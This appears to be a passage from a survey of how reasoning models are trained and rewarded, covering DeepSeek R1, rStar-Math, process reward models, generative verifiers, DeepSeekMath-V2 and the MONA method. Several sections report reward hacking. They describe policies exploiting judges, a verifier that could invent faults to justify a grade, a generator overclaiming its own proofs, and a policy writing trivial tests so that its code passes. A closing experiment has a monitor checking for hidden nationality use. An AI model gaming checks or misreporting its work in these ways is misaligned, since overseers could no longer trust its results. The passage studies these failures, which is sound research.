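DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. It prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched over those steps with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the solutions the search found. DeepSeek planned to improve the models by repeating this cycle, much as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, which sometimes left the model stuck with a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train, and a poor one misdirects every step of the search.

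R1-Zero shows that developers can build a strong reasoning model without step rewards. Finding out whether step rewards would have helped would take a second run of the same size with them added. That run might reach the same accuracy with far fewer than 5.3 million solutions, much as progress rewards sped up training in Setlur and colleagues' smaller experiments. DeepSeek cautions that its own failures with these methods don't mean they can't work.

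### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. The table gives the score after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. AlpacaEval 2.0 tests models on general requests and measures how often a judge prefers their replies.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
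| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on answers and format | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on selected model solutions and general text | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1, stage 4 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

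The extra stages greatly improved R1's ordinary replies and its programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, R1 scored 65.9 and R1-Zero scored 50.0. The stages did little for mathematics and science, where R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

In the last stage, DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests that no program can grade. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model read the whole response, including the chain of thought, but gave it a single score, so it provided no feedback on individual steps. DeepSeek added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. This risk supports DeepSeek's general distrust of learned rewards, although these reward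 models did not judge mathematical steps.

In two of its four training stages, R1 imitated written chains of thought, which Uesato and colleagues would have counted as process supervision. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples from R1, a method called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning instead reached only 47.0%. Smaller models therefore learned long reasoning with the least compute by copying it token by token, even though nobody had judged whether each step was right.

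### Other open recipes

Before R1, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) called training with rewards based on answer checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 3 models first to imitate good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with RLVR on GSM8K and MATH problems and on instructions with checkable constraints.

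Two other projects made much more use of step scores. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents an attempt to reproduce o1 that began the day OpenAI announced it. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system built at Microsoft Research Asia around two small models.

| Recipe | Date | What the policy learned from | Role of step scores | Result |
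|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 Replication Journey | October 2024 | 327 long chains, then pairs of right and wrong solutions | Pruned the search trees behind the chains | 47.2% on 500 MATH problems |
| Tülu 3, 405 billion parameters | November 2024 (this model January 2025) | Written responses, preferences, then answer checks | None in the reward | MATH from 59.9% to 67.3% in the last stage |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | Answer and format checks | Tried and dropped | AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% |
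| rStar-Math, 7 billion parameters | January 2025 | Solutions found by search | Guided the search, in training and in use | MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, with search |

The results are not comparable between rows because the starting models differ so much. Nearly half of Tülu 3's improvement on MATH in the last stage made up for a loss during preference training, which had lowered its score from 63.4% to 59.9%. On GSM8K, where preference training had not lowered the score, Lambert and colleagues report a rise from 94.2% to 95.5%.

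*Escaping the Verifier* (November 2025) describes RLVR as the standard way to produce strong chains of thought and GRPO as its dominant algorithm. A particular model may still have been trained with step rewards, since a developer can combine them with a check of the final answer, as PRIME does.

### Writing down the wrong turns

Qin and colleagues studied the eight sample chains of thought that OpenAI had published. The one for a mathematics problem was 18,751 tokens long, and the model wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively" where it changed course. They concluded that o1 had learned from whole explorations, including the mistakes, and set out to write similar training examples.

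To do this, they built a tree of possible steps for each problem. With three continuations per step and ten levels, the last level alone would contain 59,049 steps, so they needed a scorer to prune the tree. If only three steps are kept at each level, the policy has to generate fewer than 100. They first used the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, but it performed poorly on hard problems. When tested on judging steps, it had an F1 of 0.734, compared with 0.855 for o1-mini with no special training. They then switched to o1-mini, which marked each step right or wrong.

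A program then walked through each tree, following some wrong branches before backtracking, and noted why each wrong step was wrong. Models trained on the resulting drafts did poorly, so Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them as continuous text, which produced 327 long chains. As a control, they trained the same model on 327 direct solutions from the same trees.

| Training | Model first fine-tuned on other solutions | Model first fine-tuned on PRM800K solutions |
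|---|---|---|
| Before either | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| 327 direct solutions | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| 327 long chains | 47.0% | 42.8% |
| Long chains, then preference pairs | 47.2% | 44.0% |

A gain of eight points is large for so few examples, though GPT-4o's rewriting may account for part of it. The last row shows the result of also training on pairs of solutions sorted by final answer, which helped very little.

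The new chains looked like o1's, but some of their checking was superficial. In one printed example, the model has to find a + b from the product of two polynomials and wrongly gets a = −3.5. It tests this value on one coefficient, gets −16 = −10 − 7, and writes that this "checks", although the right-hand side is −17. The next coefficient exposes the error, so the model corrects a to −3 and gives the right answer, −1. Grading only the final answer would miss both errors, which grading each step would catch.

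In *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), the team replaced the trees with distillation as a cheaper and more reliable source of long chains. OpenAI showed only a summary of o1-mini's chain of thought, so the researchers prompted o1-mini to expand the summary, according to the overview *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024). A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the results beat o1-preview on AIME. The overview points out that this doesn't mean the Qwen model had overtaken o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview on AIME.

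### A search that trains its own scorer

Guan and colleagues kept the search tree and tried to make its scores more reliable. In their system, each step pairs a line of reasoning with Python code that carries it out, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. This catches broken calculations but not every mistake in reasoning. In the fraction problem discussed earlier, code for the wrong equation, 5x = 6x + 14, would still run without errors.

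When a solution reaches the right answer, every step on its path gains a point, and when it reaches a wrong one, every step loses a point. Dividing by the number of visits gives the step's value, $Q$. A step on the path of six right and two wrong solutions has $Q=(6-2)/8=0.5$, which is the same information as a soft rollout label of 0.75 on a different scale. To choose which step $s$ to explore next, the search picks the highest

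$$Q(s)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the step, $N_{\text{parent}}$ the number of visits to the step before it, and $c$ a constant. The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried. With $c=1$ and ten visits to the parent, a step with $Q=0.5$ after eight visits scores 1.04, and a step with $Q=0$ after two visits scores 1.07. The search therefore tries the less explored one.

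Guan and colleagues considered even these values too rough to use as labels. They reliably separate good steps from bad ones, but they can't tell the best of several good steps from the second best. The researchers therefore trained their PRM on comparisons. At each point in a solution they took the two steps with the highest values and the two with the lowest, provided that the high ones led to right answers and the low ones to wrong answers. The loss for each pair is

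$$-\log\sigma\left(r^{+}-r^{-}\right),$$

where $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the PRM's scores for the better and the worse step, and $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. The PRM only has to put the good step above the bad one, so small errors in $Q$ do no harm. Guan and colleagues report that it worked better than a PRM trained on the values themselves.

They repeated the whole process four times on 747,000 problems. In each round, both models learned from the solutions the search produced. From the third round on, the PRM also gave each new step in the search a starting value. The PRM helped find the solutions that the policy learned from and guided the search on new problems, but it never supplied a reward for reinforcement learning.

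With eight searches per problem, rStar-Math's 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.4% on MATH, and with 64 it scored 90.0%. On AIME 2024 it scored 53.3%, above o1-preview (44.6%) but below o1-mini (56.7%). A Qwen model of the same size, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's chains of thought, scored 92.8% on MATH and 55.5% on AIME with a single attempt per problem. Without search or a PRM, it did slightly better than rStar-Math, but it needed a much stronger reasoning model as its teacher.

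rStar-Math also succeeded at repeated self-improvement through tree search, which DeepSeek had found so difficult. The likeliest explanation is that it had an easier task. It dealt only with mathematics, and its code marked exactly where each step ended, while DeepSeek wanted a method for general reasoning.

### The afterlife of PRM800K's test problems

PRM800K also gave developers of outcome-trained models a standard test, the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues picked at random and held out. These are the only MATH problems safe for testing a model trained on PRM800K, since its training data may include any of the others. Qin and colleagues, for example, trained on 6,998 of the dataset's correct solutions and tested on the 500 problems.

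Projects that took nothing else from PRM800K also used the set, now known as MATH-500. DeepSeek reports R1's scores on it at every stage, and *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024), which introduced the predecessor of rStar-Math, used it too. Guan and colleagues call their benchmark MATH, but the scores they list for DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B-Preview are identical to DeepSeek's, so they almost certainly used the same 500 problems.

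MATH-500 is now so easy that it no longer separates strong models. R1-Zero scored 95.9% and R1 97.3%, a difference of seven problems. Even DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 90.2%, although it solved half as many AIME problems as R1.

OpenAI also released the program it used to mark answers. It extends the rules from the original MATH dataset with a symbolic algebra package, which can recognise that two differently written expressions are equal. The program is deliberately strict and sometimes rejects a correct answer. In testing, this lowers a model's score by a fraction of a point. In training, a reward from such a grader would push the policy away from sound solutions that express the answer in an unusual form. It is harder to establish how many developers train with OpenAI's program than how many test on its 500 problems, because developers who report a score name the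 benchmark but not the grader.

### Do right answers bring sound steps?

If training doesn't reward the reasoning steps, they might get worse as the answers get better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tested this with CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of the common measure Pass@K. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts a solution only if its reasoning is also correct. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem, and four have the right answer, but only one of those four has correct reasoning. For two solutions drawn at random, Pass@2 is 67% and CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

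DeepSeek's early work with GRPO made right answers more frequent but did not increase Pass@K, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in K attempts. Pass@K gives full credit for right answers reached through flawed reasoning, so this result does not establish that the training taught the model nothing new. Other researchers compared a base model with its trained version on five mathematics benchmarks. They argue that training on answers does encourage correct reasoning once flawed solutions are excluded, though the pattern differed between benchmarks.

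They also offer a theoretical argument, of which a simple version goes as follows. Let $p$ be the share of a policy's solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound solution gets the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a flawed one does. The average reward is $\mu=p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$. Relative to this average, a sound solution can expect

$$\alpha-\mu=(1-p)(\alpha-\beta),$$

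and a flawed one can expect $-p(\alpha-\beta)$. As long as sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, an outcome reward favours it. With $p=0.5$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$, the two figures are +0.3 and −0.3.

This holds only on average. In the same example, a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, so the update makes that mistake more likely. Training also favours sound reasoning less strongly as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$, for instance on multiple-choice questions that a model can often guess. The researchers claim the effect only for the problems used in training and do not guarantee that it carries over to others.

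Their evidence depends on the judge. Uesato and colleagues had people read the solutions, but here the judge was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained on the output of a later version of R1. It read each chain several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable. Repetition reduces random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. Because R1 was trained on outcomes, a judge trained on its output may well overlook the faults that such training tends to produce.

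Two later studies are less encouraging. Palandye and colleagues found valid reasoning in fewer solutions after they trained a very small model on answers alone, though their sample was small. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues for the claim in its title. In one test, the researchers gave a second model the question and the chain of thought and asked it to predict the answer. If it can't, the chain probably leaves out something a reader would need. They also used answer rewards to train a model that replies without any reasoning, which helps show how much a written chain contributes.

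These findings are consistent with the theoretical argument. Outcome rewards can make sound reasoning more common and still leave many chains that a reader can't check or that have little influence on the answer. A developer may accept this for problems with numerical answers. In a proof, however, the argument is the result, and DeepSeek graded the argument itself in a later model, DeepSeekMath-V2.

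## Verifiers that write out their checks

A numerical PRM must score a step immediately after reading it, so it uses no more computation on a subtle error than on an obvious one. A generative verifier writes an analysis and then gives its verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* calls these the "think" and "judge" stages.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Generative Verifiers* with a GSM8K problem. Tim replaces a $60-a-month cable package with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bought together. He therefore pays $10 + $16 = $26 and saves $34. One model missed the word "each", priced the pair at $8 and answered $42. A numerical reward model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier checked it line by line, calculated that the pair should cost $16, and scored it 0.0015.

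The score comes from the probability of a single word. After writing its check $v$ of a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, the verifier answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Single checks contain errors of their own, so the researchers average over $K=32$ of them:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_k).$$

The training checks needed sound reasoning as well as correct verdicts, because a random guess is correct half the time. The researchers therefore gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a reference solution to compare against while it wrote the checks, then kept only the checks with correct verdicts. The verifier learned to reproduce these checks by ordinary next-token prediction, without seeing the reference. Using a 9-billion-parameter verifier to choose among Gemini's solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to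 93.4%, and the generative verifier outperformed numerical ones. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems also helped on the 500 MATH problems, though its verdicts were less certain. For example, it gave one faulty solution an average score of 0.438, only slightly favoring "No".

These verifiers check solutions step by step, but their training labels record only whether the final answer was right. In Lambert's classification, they are therefore outcome reward models (ORMs).

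### Step labels for written checks

Reasoning models can write such checks without special training, which is how o1-mini beat every PRM in the first ProcessBench comparison. Smaller open models are less dependable. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that some got stuck in loops or began to solve the problem themselves. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 gave no usable verdict on 13% to 19% of solutions. Its check of one geometry solution called several steps doubtful but still concluded "yes, but with some reservations".

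Their remedy, ThinkPRM, needs very little data. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned several reasoning models on them. To score a solution, ThinkPRM writes its check and then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is

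$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained a numerical PRM from the same 14-billion-parameter model on all of the roughly 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on the harder parts of ProcessBench. It also did better outside mathematics, by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems, although neither verifier had trained on those subjects. The physics and programming test sets had only 86 questions and 200 problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems.

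Another of their experiments compared two ways of filtering a larger pool of checks. Keeping only checks whose step verdicts all matched the human labels left 65,000, while requiring only the last verdict to match the correctness of the final answer left 128,000. The verifier trained on the smaller set was clearly better at guiding a beam search. So human step labels remained useful even for a model that could already write a plausible check.

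ThinkPRM has two weaknesses that numerical scorers can also have. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank solutions with similar scores. After it labels one step incorrect, it is more likely to label later steps incorrect.

### Learning to judge by trial and error

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained their judge with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They first taught the policy to divide its own solutions into coherent chunks, because splitting at blank lines often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces. This reduced the average number of steps from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller of their two models, with no loss of accuracy.

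They then ran 16 rollouts from the end of each chunk and compared success rates before and after it. In one version, a chunk counts as good if the rate after it is more than 0.7 times the rate before. A step that lowers the rate from 75% to 25% has a ratio of 0.33, so it counts as bad, although it got a hard label of 1 in the earlier example. The judge writes an analysis of each chunk, ends with "Positive" or "Negative", and gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

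Xiong and colleagues varied one factor at a time, which let them separate the effect of writing out checks from the effect of reinforcement learning. The figures are average ProcessBench scores.

| Training of the judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict, fine-tuning | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Bare verdict, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written check, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

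For the larger model, about half of the gain came from reinforcement learning and half from writing out the check. For the smaller one, writing out the check added only 1.9 points, presumably because the model couldn't reason well enough to benefit from it. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on filtered written checks, it scored just 23.1. Khalifa and colleagues got good results from fine-tuning, but they started from reasoning models and had human labels.

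The best version of StepWiser scored 61.9, while the Qwen team's numerical PRM of the same size had scored 73.5 after training on labels that rollouts and a model judge agreed on. The starting models differ, but the comparison suggests that a written check doesn't make up for poor labels.

The advantage also shrank when the judge guided a search. The policy wrote one chunk at a time and retried any chunk the judge rejected, up to five times. On the 500 MATH problems, this raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.9% using the best numerical judge, a difference of about ten problems.

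StepWiser's labels still depend on rollouts, which become almost useless when a reasoning model writes them. *Athena* (2025) reports that with a small distilled version of R1 as the completer, more than 98% of steps were labeled correct. The model usually noticed an earlier mistake and recovered, so even a false step led to the right answer. A person or model therefore has to read such a step to label it.

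### The price of a written check

A numerical verifier reads each solution once, whereas a generative verifier writes out every check. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that generating $N$ solutions and checking each one $M$ times produces $N(1+M)$ long texts, or 1,056 for 32 solutions with 32 checks each. The computation spent on those checks could instead have produced about a thousand more solutions, so the paper argues that numerical verifiers are particularly attractive when computation is limited.

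ThinkPRM and StepWiser used this extra computation when they outperformed numerical PRMs. Khalifa and colleagues also compared ThinkPRM with an untrained model judge using equal numbers of tokens, and ThinkPRM scored 7.2 points higher. That result shows that training improves written checks, but it doesn't show that they are the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) finds that as the compute budget grows, the number of solutions should rise 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks on each. Training numerical PRMs is also becoming more efficient. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how much it shifts a model's probabilities towards the right answer and away from wrong ones. Labelling steps this way took 84% less time than using rollouts, and PRMs trained on the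 labels were more accurate.

### Grading a proof

For problems with a numerical answer, some alternatives to a written check take less compute. Fewer alternatives exist for proofs, because sound and faulty attempts end with the same statement, so neither an answer check nor rollouts can distinguish them.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often approve invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. To train a better verifier, they collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

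The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a summary of any faults, and assigns one of the three grades. If the mathematicians' grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, it earns

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

provided that it keeps to the required format. Nothing in this reward depends on the faults it lists. A verifier could give a bad proof the right grade, invent a fault to explain it, and earn full marks.

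To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the criticisms. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from them to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's grade, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became another factor in the verifier's reward, so inventing a fault lowers that reward even when the verifier's grade is right. In the final design, they trained one model to do both tasks.

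### Paying for honest self-assessment

The verifier's grade serves as the reward for a third role, the generator that writes the proofs. At first the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. So the researchers asked it to follow each proof with an assessment in the same format as the verifier's, and rewarded both parts:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

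Here $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's grade for its own proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the self-assessment. The table shows the rewards when the output has the right format and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1, an assumption that favors the false claims.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
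| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure earns a much smaller reward than a good proof, but it can still have a large effect under the GRPO formula given earlier. Suppose the generator writes four worthless proofs and admits the failure of only one. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. After division by the standard deviation, the attempt with the admission gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single right answer would get under an ordinary answer check. With no reward for self-assessment, the generator would have learned nothing from this group.

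As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by having the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check each reported fault repeatedly, with a vote deciding whether the fault was real. If the votes upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If they upheld no faults, it got 1. Unclear cases were sent to mathematicians or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grades replaced human ones entirely.

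### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 written checks of each, or 4,096 checks per problem. It kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight checks, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Contest | Problems solved | Points |
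|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with part marks for another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the third, 118 points out of 120, compares with 90 for the best human contestant. DeepSeek chose the graders, and its model had the help of thousands of automated checks, which human contestants don't get. But because people graded the proofs, these results are stronger evidence than the company's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that comparison, DeepSeek's own verifier graded all three models, and DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy that verifier.

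### One grade for the whole argument

DeepSeekMath-V2 brings back human judgement of the reasoning itself, which rollout labels had dropped. A model learns from mathematicians' judgements, and a proof with a missing justification loses marks even if its conclusion is true. This is close to Lightman and colleagues' second motive for process supervision, to reward reasoning that people can check.

These verifiers help less with credit assignment, the first motive for process supervision. The verifier checks individual steps but returns a single grade, so GRPO gives every token of a proof the same advantage. The grade depends on the steps but applies to the whole solution, so it isn't process supervision in the strict sense. A single grade does have a practical benefit, because padding a proof with trivial steps can't raise it the way padding raised summed step scores.

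The verifier also reads only the finished proof, not the generator's chain of thought, so the reward favours a clear proof but does not score the search for it.

### Rubrics and agents

The simplest extension beyond mathematics is still a form of outcome supervision. It keeps the reference answers but replaces the program that checks responses against them. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains policies in a variety of subjects with a generative verifier that compares each response with a reference answer. The reward is the verifier's confidence that the two match, so it can credit correct answers that are worded differently.

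Much written work has no single reference answer, so developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge to apply. A rubric for a summary of a medical trial might give three points for the main result, two for the number of patients and one for a limitation. DeepSeek's three grades for proofs are a short rubric. But a rubric rewards what its criteria mention, so a policy could learn to name some limitation every time, even if it doesn't matter.

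In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe rubrics and model judges as ways to apply human criteria to far more text than people could read, for example in creative writing and open-ended questions. They stress that the scores remain proxies for what the developer wants, and that reliable rewards for such tasks are still hard to get.

Agents are harder to supervise because they act many times, each action changes what they can do next, and they see only part of their surroundings. If an agent books a train using an outdated timetable, a judge that reads its log sees the same timetable and may approve every step. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish such judgements from rewards based on consequences, such as whether a program runs or the state of a system has changed. Consequences are harder to fake, but a failed booking doesn't show which of 50 actions caused the failure. Implicit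 step rewards for agents are one attempt to solve this credit assignment problem.

### When the policy learns to please the judge

A policy can learn to exploit these judges' mistakes, as earlier policies exploited those of PRMs. A judge that writes out its reasons would probably catch a reply such as "Happy Birthday", but it can still miss subtler errors. Even DeepSeek's reward for honesty depends only on whether the generator agrees with the verifier, so if the verifier misses a gap in a proof, the generator gets the full reward for calling the proof complete.

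Repeating the check helps up to a point. A vote over eight checks raised StepWiser's ProcessBench scores by 1.3 to 2.2 points. Averaging four of ThinkPRM's checks added more than 5 points in a beam search, but in best-of-N selection, averaging eight was hardly better than averaging four. Repetition can catch errors that a verifier detects only occasionally, but not errors it never detects. If a verifier detects an error in 5% of its checks, for example, 64 independent checks will all miss it about 4% of the time.

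Unbalanced training data can also weaken a verifier. When Xiong and colleagues left more good steps than bad ones in StepWiser's data, the judge learned to approve too many steps, and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. A policy trained against such a judge would have many errors to exploit.

DeepSeek found that its meta-verifier raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores and the verifier had just been trained to raise them.

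Retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs should close some gaps as they appear. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with those of experts, but they don't give a rate. The generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier inherits from both, so they may well miss the same errors. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines. The competition results are the best available evidence that this had not happened in DeepSeekMath-V2, since mathematicians accepted the proofs that had passed all 64 checks, but the results cover only 24 problems.

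Mathematics allows a stricter check. Proof assistants such as Lean check every inference in a proof written in a formal language, so a policy can't get an invalid proof accepted by making it sound convincing. Seed-Prover, which writes such proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. Medical summaries and travel bookings can't be checked this way.

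## Whether step supervision made reasoning legible

The argument that feedback on steps would make AI systems safer originated outside work on mathematics. Stuhlmüller and Byun set it out in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), which explains why their research organisation, Ought, had committed to the method. They credit the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, lead author of DeepMind's comparison of process and outcome feedback.

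"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" gives two reasons people can trust a system: it has done well on similar tasks, or they understand what each part does and how the parts fit together. Engineers had no record of results from very similar telescopes, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its components and the plan for deploying it.

### Approval before the results are in

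Suppose a company wants a system to advise it on product launches. If the developer trains the system on the returns that follow, training favours decisions that look good in hindsight. Ought would instead train it on decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools to examine them.

Returns are only a stand-in for what the company wants. A capable enough system may be able to raise the figures more easily by compromising the sensors that report them, or by corrupting an institution, than by giving good advice. Training on returns rewards these methods even if nobody understands them. Rewarding only steps that people understand and approve gives the system much less reason to look for such methods.

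Uesato and colleagues applied this argument to written solutions, as did OpenAI in a 2023 post. According to OpenAI, step feedback rewards a model for following an aligned chain of thought, while outcome supervision may reward an unaligned process that is harder to scrutinise.

Chains of thought lack the separation between steps that Ought's design has. In that design, one network might answer a question by writing search queries, another by extracting the relevant passages and a third by summarising them, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback. Stuhlmüller and Byun also want as little unreadable information as possible to pass between the parts. In a chain of thought, a single network writes every step and its internal computation doesn't have to match the text, so approving the text means approving the process only if the text describes that process.

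Stuhlmüller and Byun expected developers to face pressure to abandon their approach, because a developer who tracks one measure can almost always improve it by training all the parts of a system together. After that, the parts no longer have separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing had already moved to this kind of training. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained on answers and format alone, is a later example.

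### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Developers under pressure to release the most capable model may reject a method that has one. OpenAI argued that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because its PRM picked correct answers more often than its ORM did. Developers would then adopt the safer method for its performance. OpenAI limited the claim to mathematics and said it was unknown how far the results generalise.

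The claim requires measuring both performance and safety, but Lightman and colleagues measured only performance. They assumed that approving steps is safer, and did not test whether people could follow the chosen solutions more easily or whether step feedback made a model less likely to conceal something.

People approved the steps in PRM800K, but this does not establish that the method itself is safe, because a policy trains against a model's imitation of their labels. One such model gave high scores to "Happy Birthday" as a solution. The closest thing to a safety measurement in the early work is Uesato and colleagues' trace error, which fell with step feedback but fell almost as far with an ORM. Trace error also counts only mistakes, so it would miss a chain of thought that contains none but still hides the reason for an answer.

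### Rewarding foresight and ignoring results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested the safety argument more directly in *MONA* (2025). They turned approval in advance into a training method of the same name, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats MONA as a new name for the idea in Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay.

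Farquhar and colleagues argue that step rewards alone don't remove the incentive to cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action $a$ at step $i$ with its own reward and with the rewards for everything that follows:

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The policy can therefore learn to use an early step to set up an easy reward later. MONA leaves out the sum and puts a judgement in its place:

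$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the estimate an overseer makes, without seeing the results, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training can still produce long plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer expects to be useful. In the GRPO example with step rewards, the sound step B1 got an advantage of −2.12 because the later steps of its solution were bad. If only its own normalised score counted, its advantage would be +0.71.

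In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A language model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. The table uses invented rewards to show the resulting incentive.

| Tests the policy writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
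|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct but too simple | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on high-quality held-out tests. The policy trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Both policies received the same step rewards, and both tried writing trivial tests during training.

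Another experiment bears more directly on legibility. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and with nationality in all of them.

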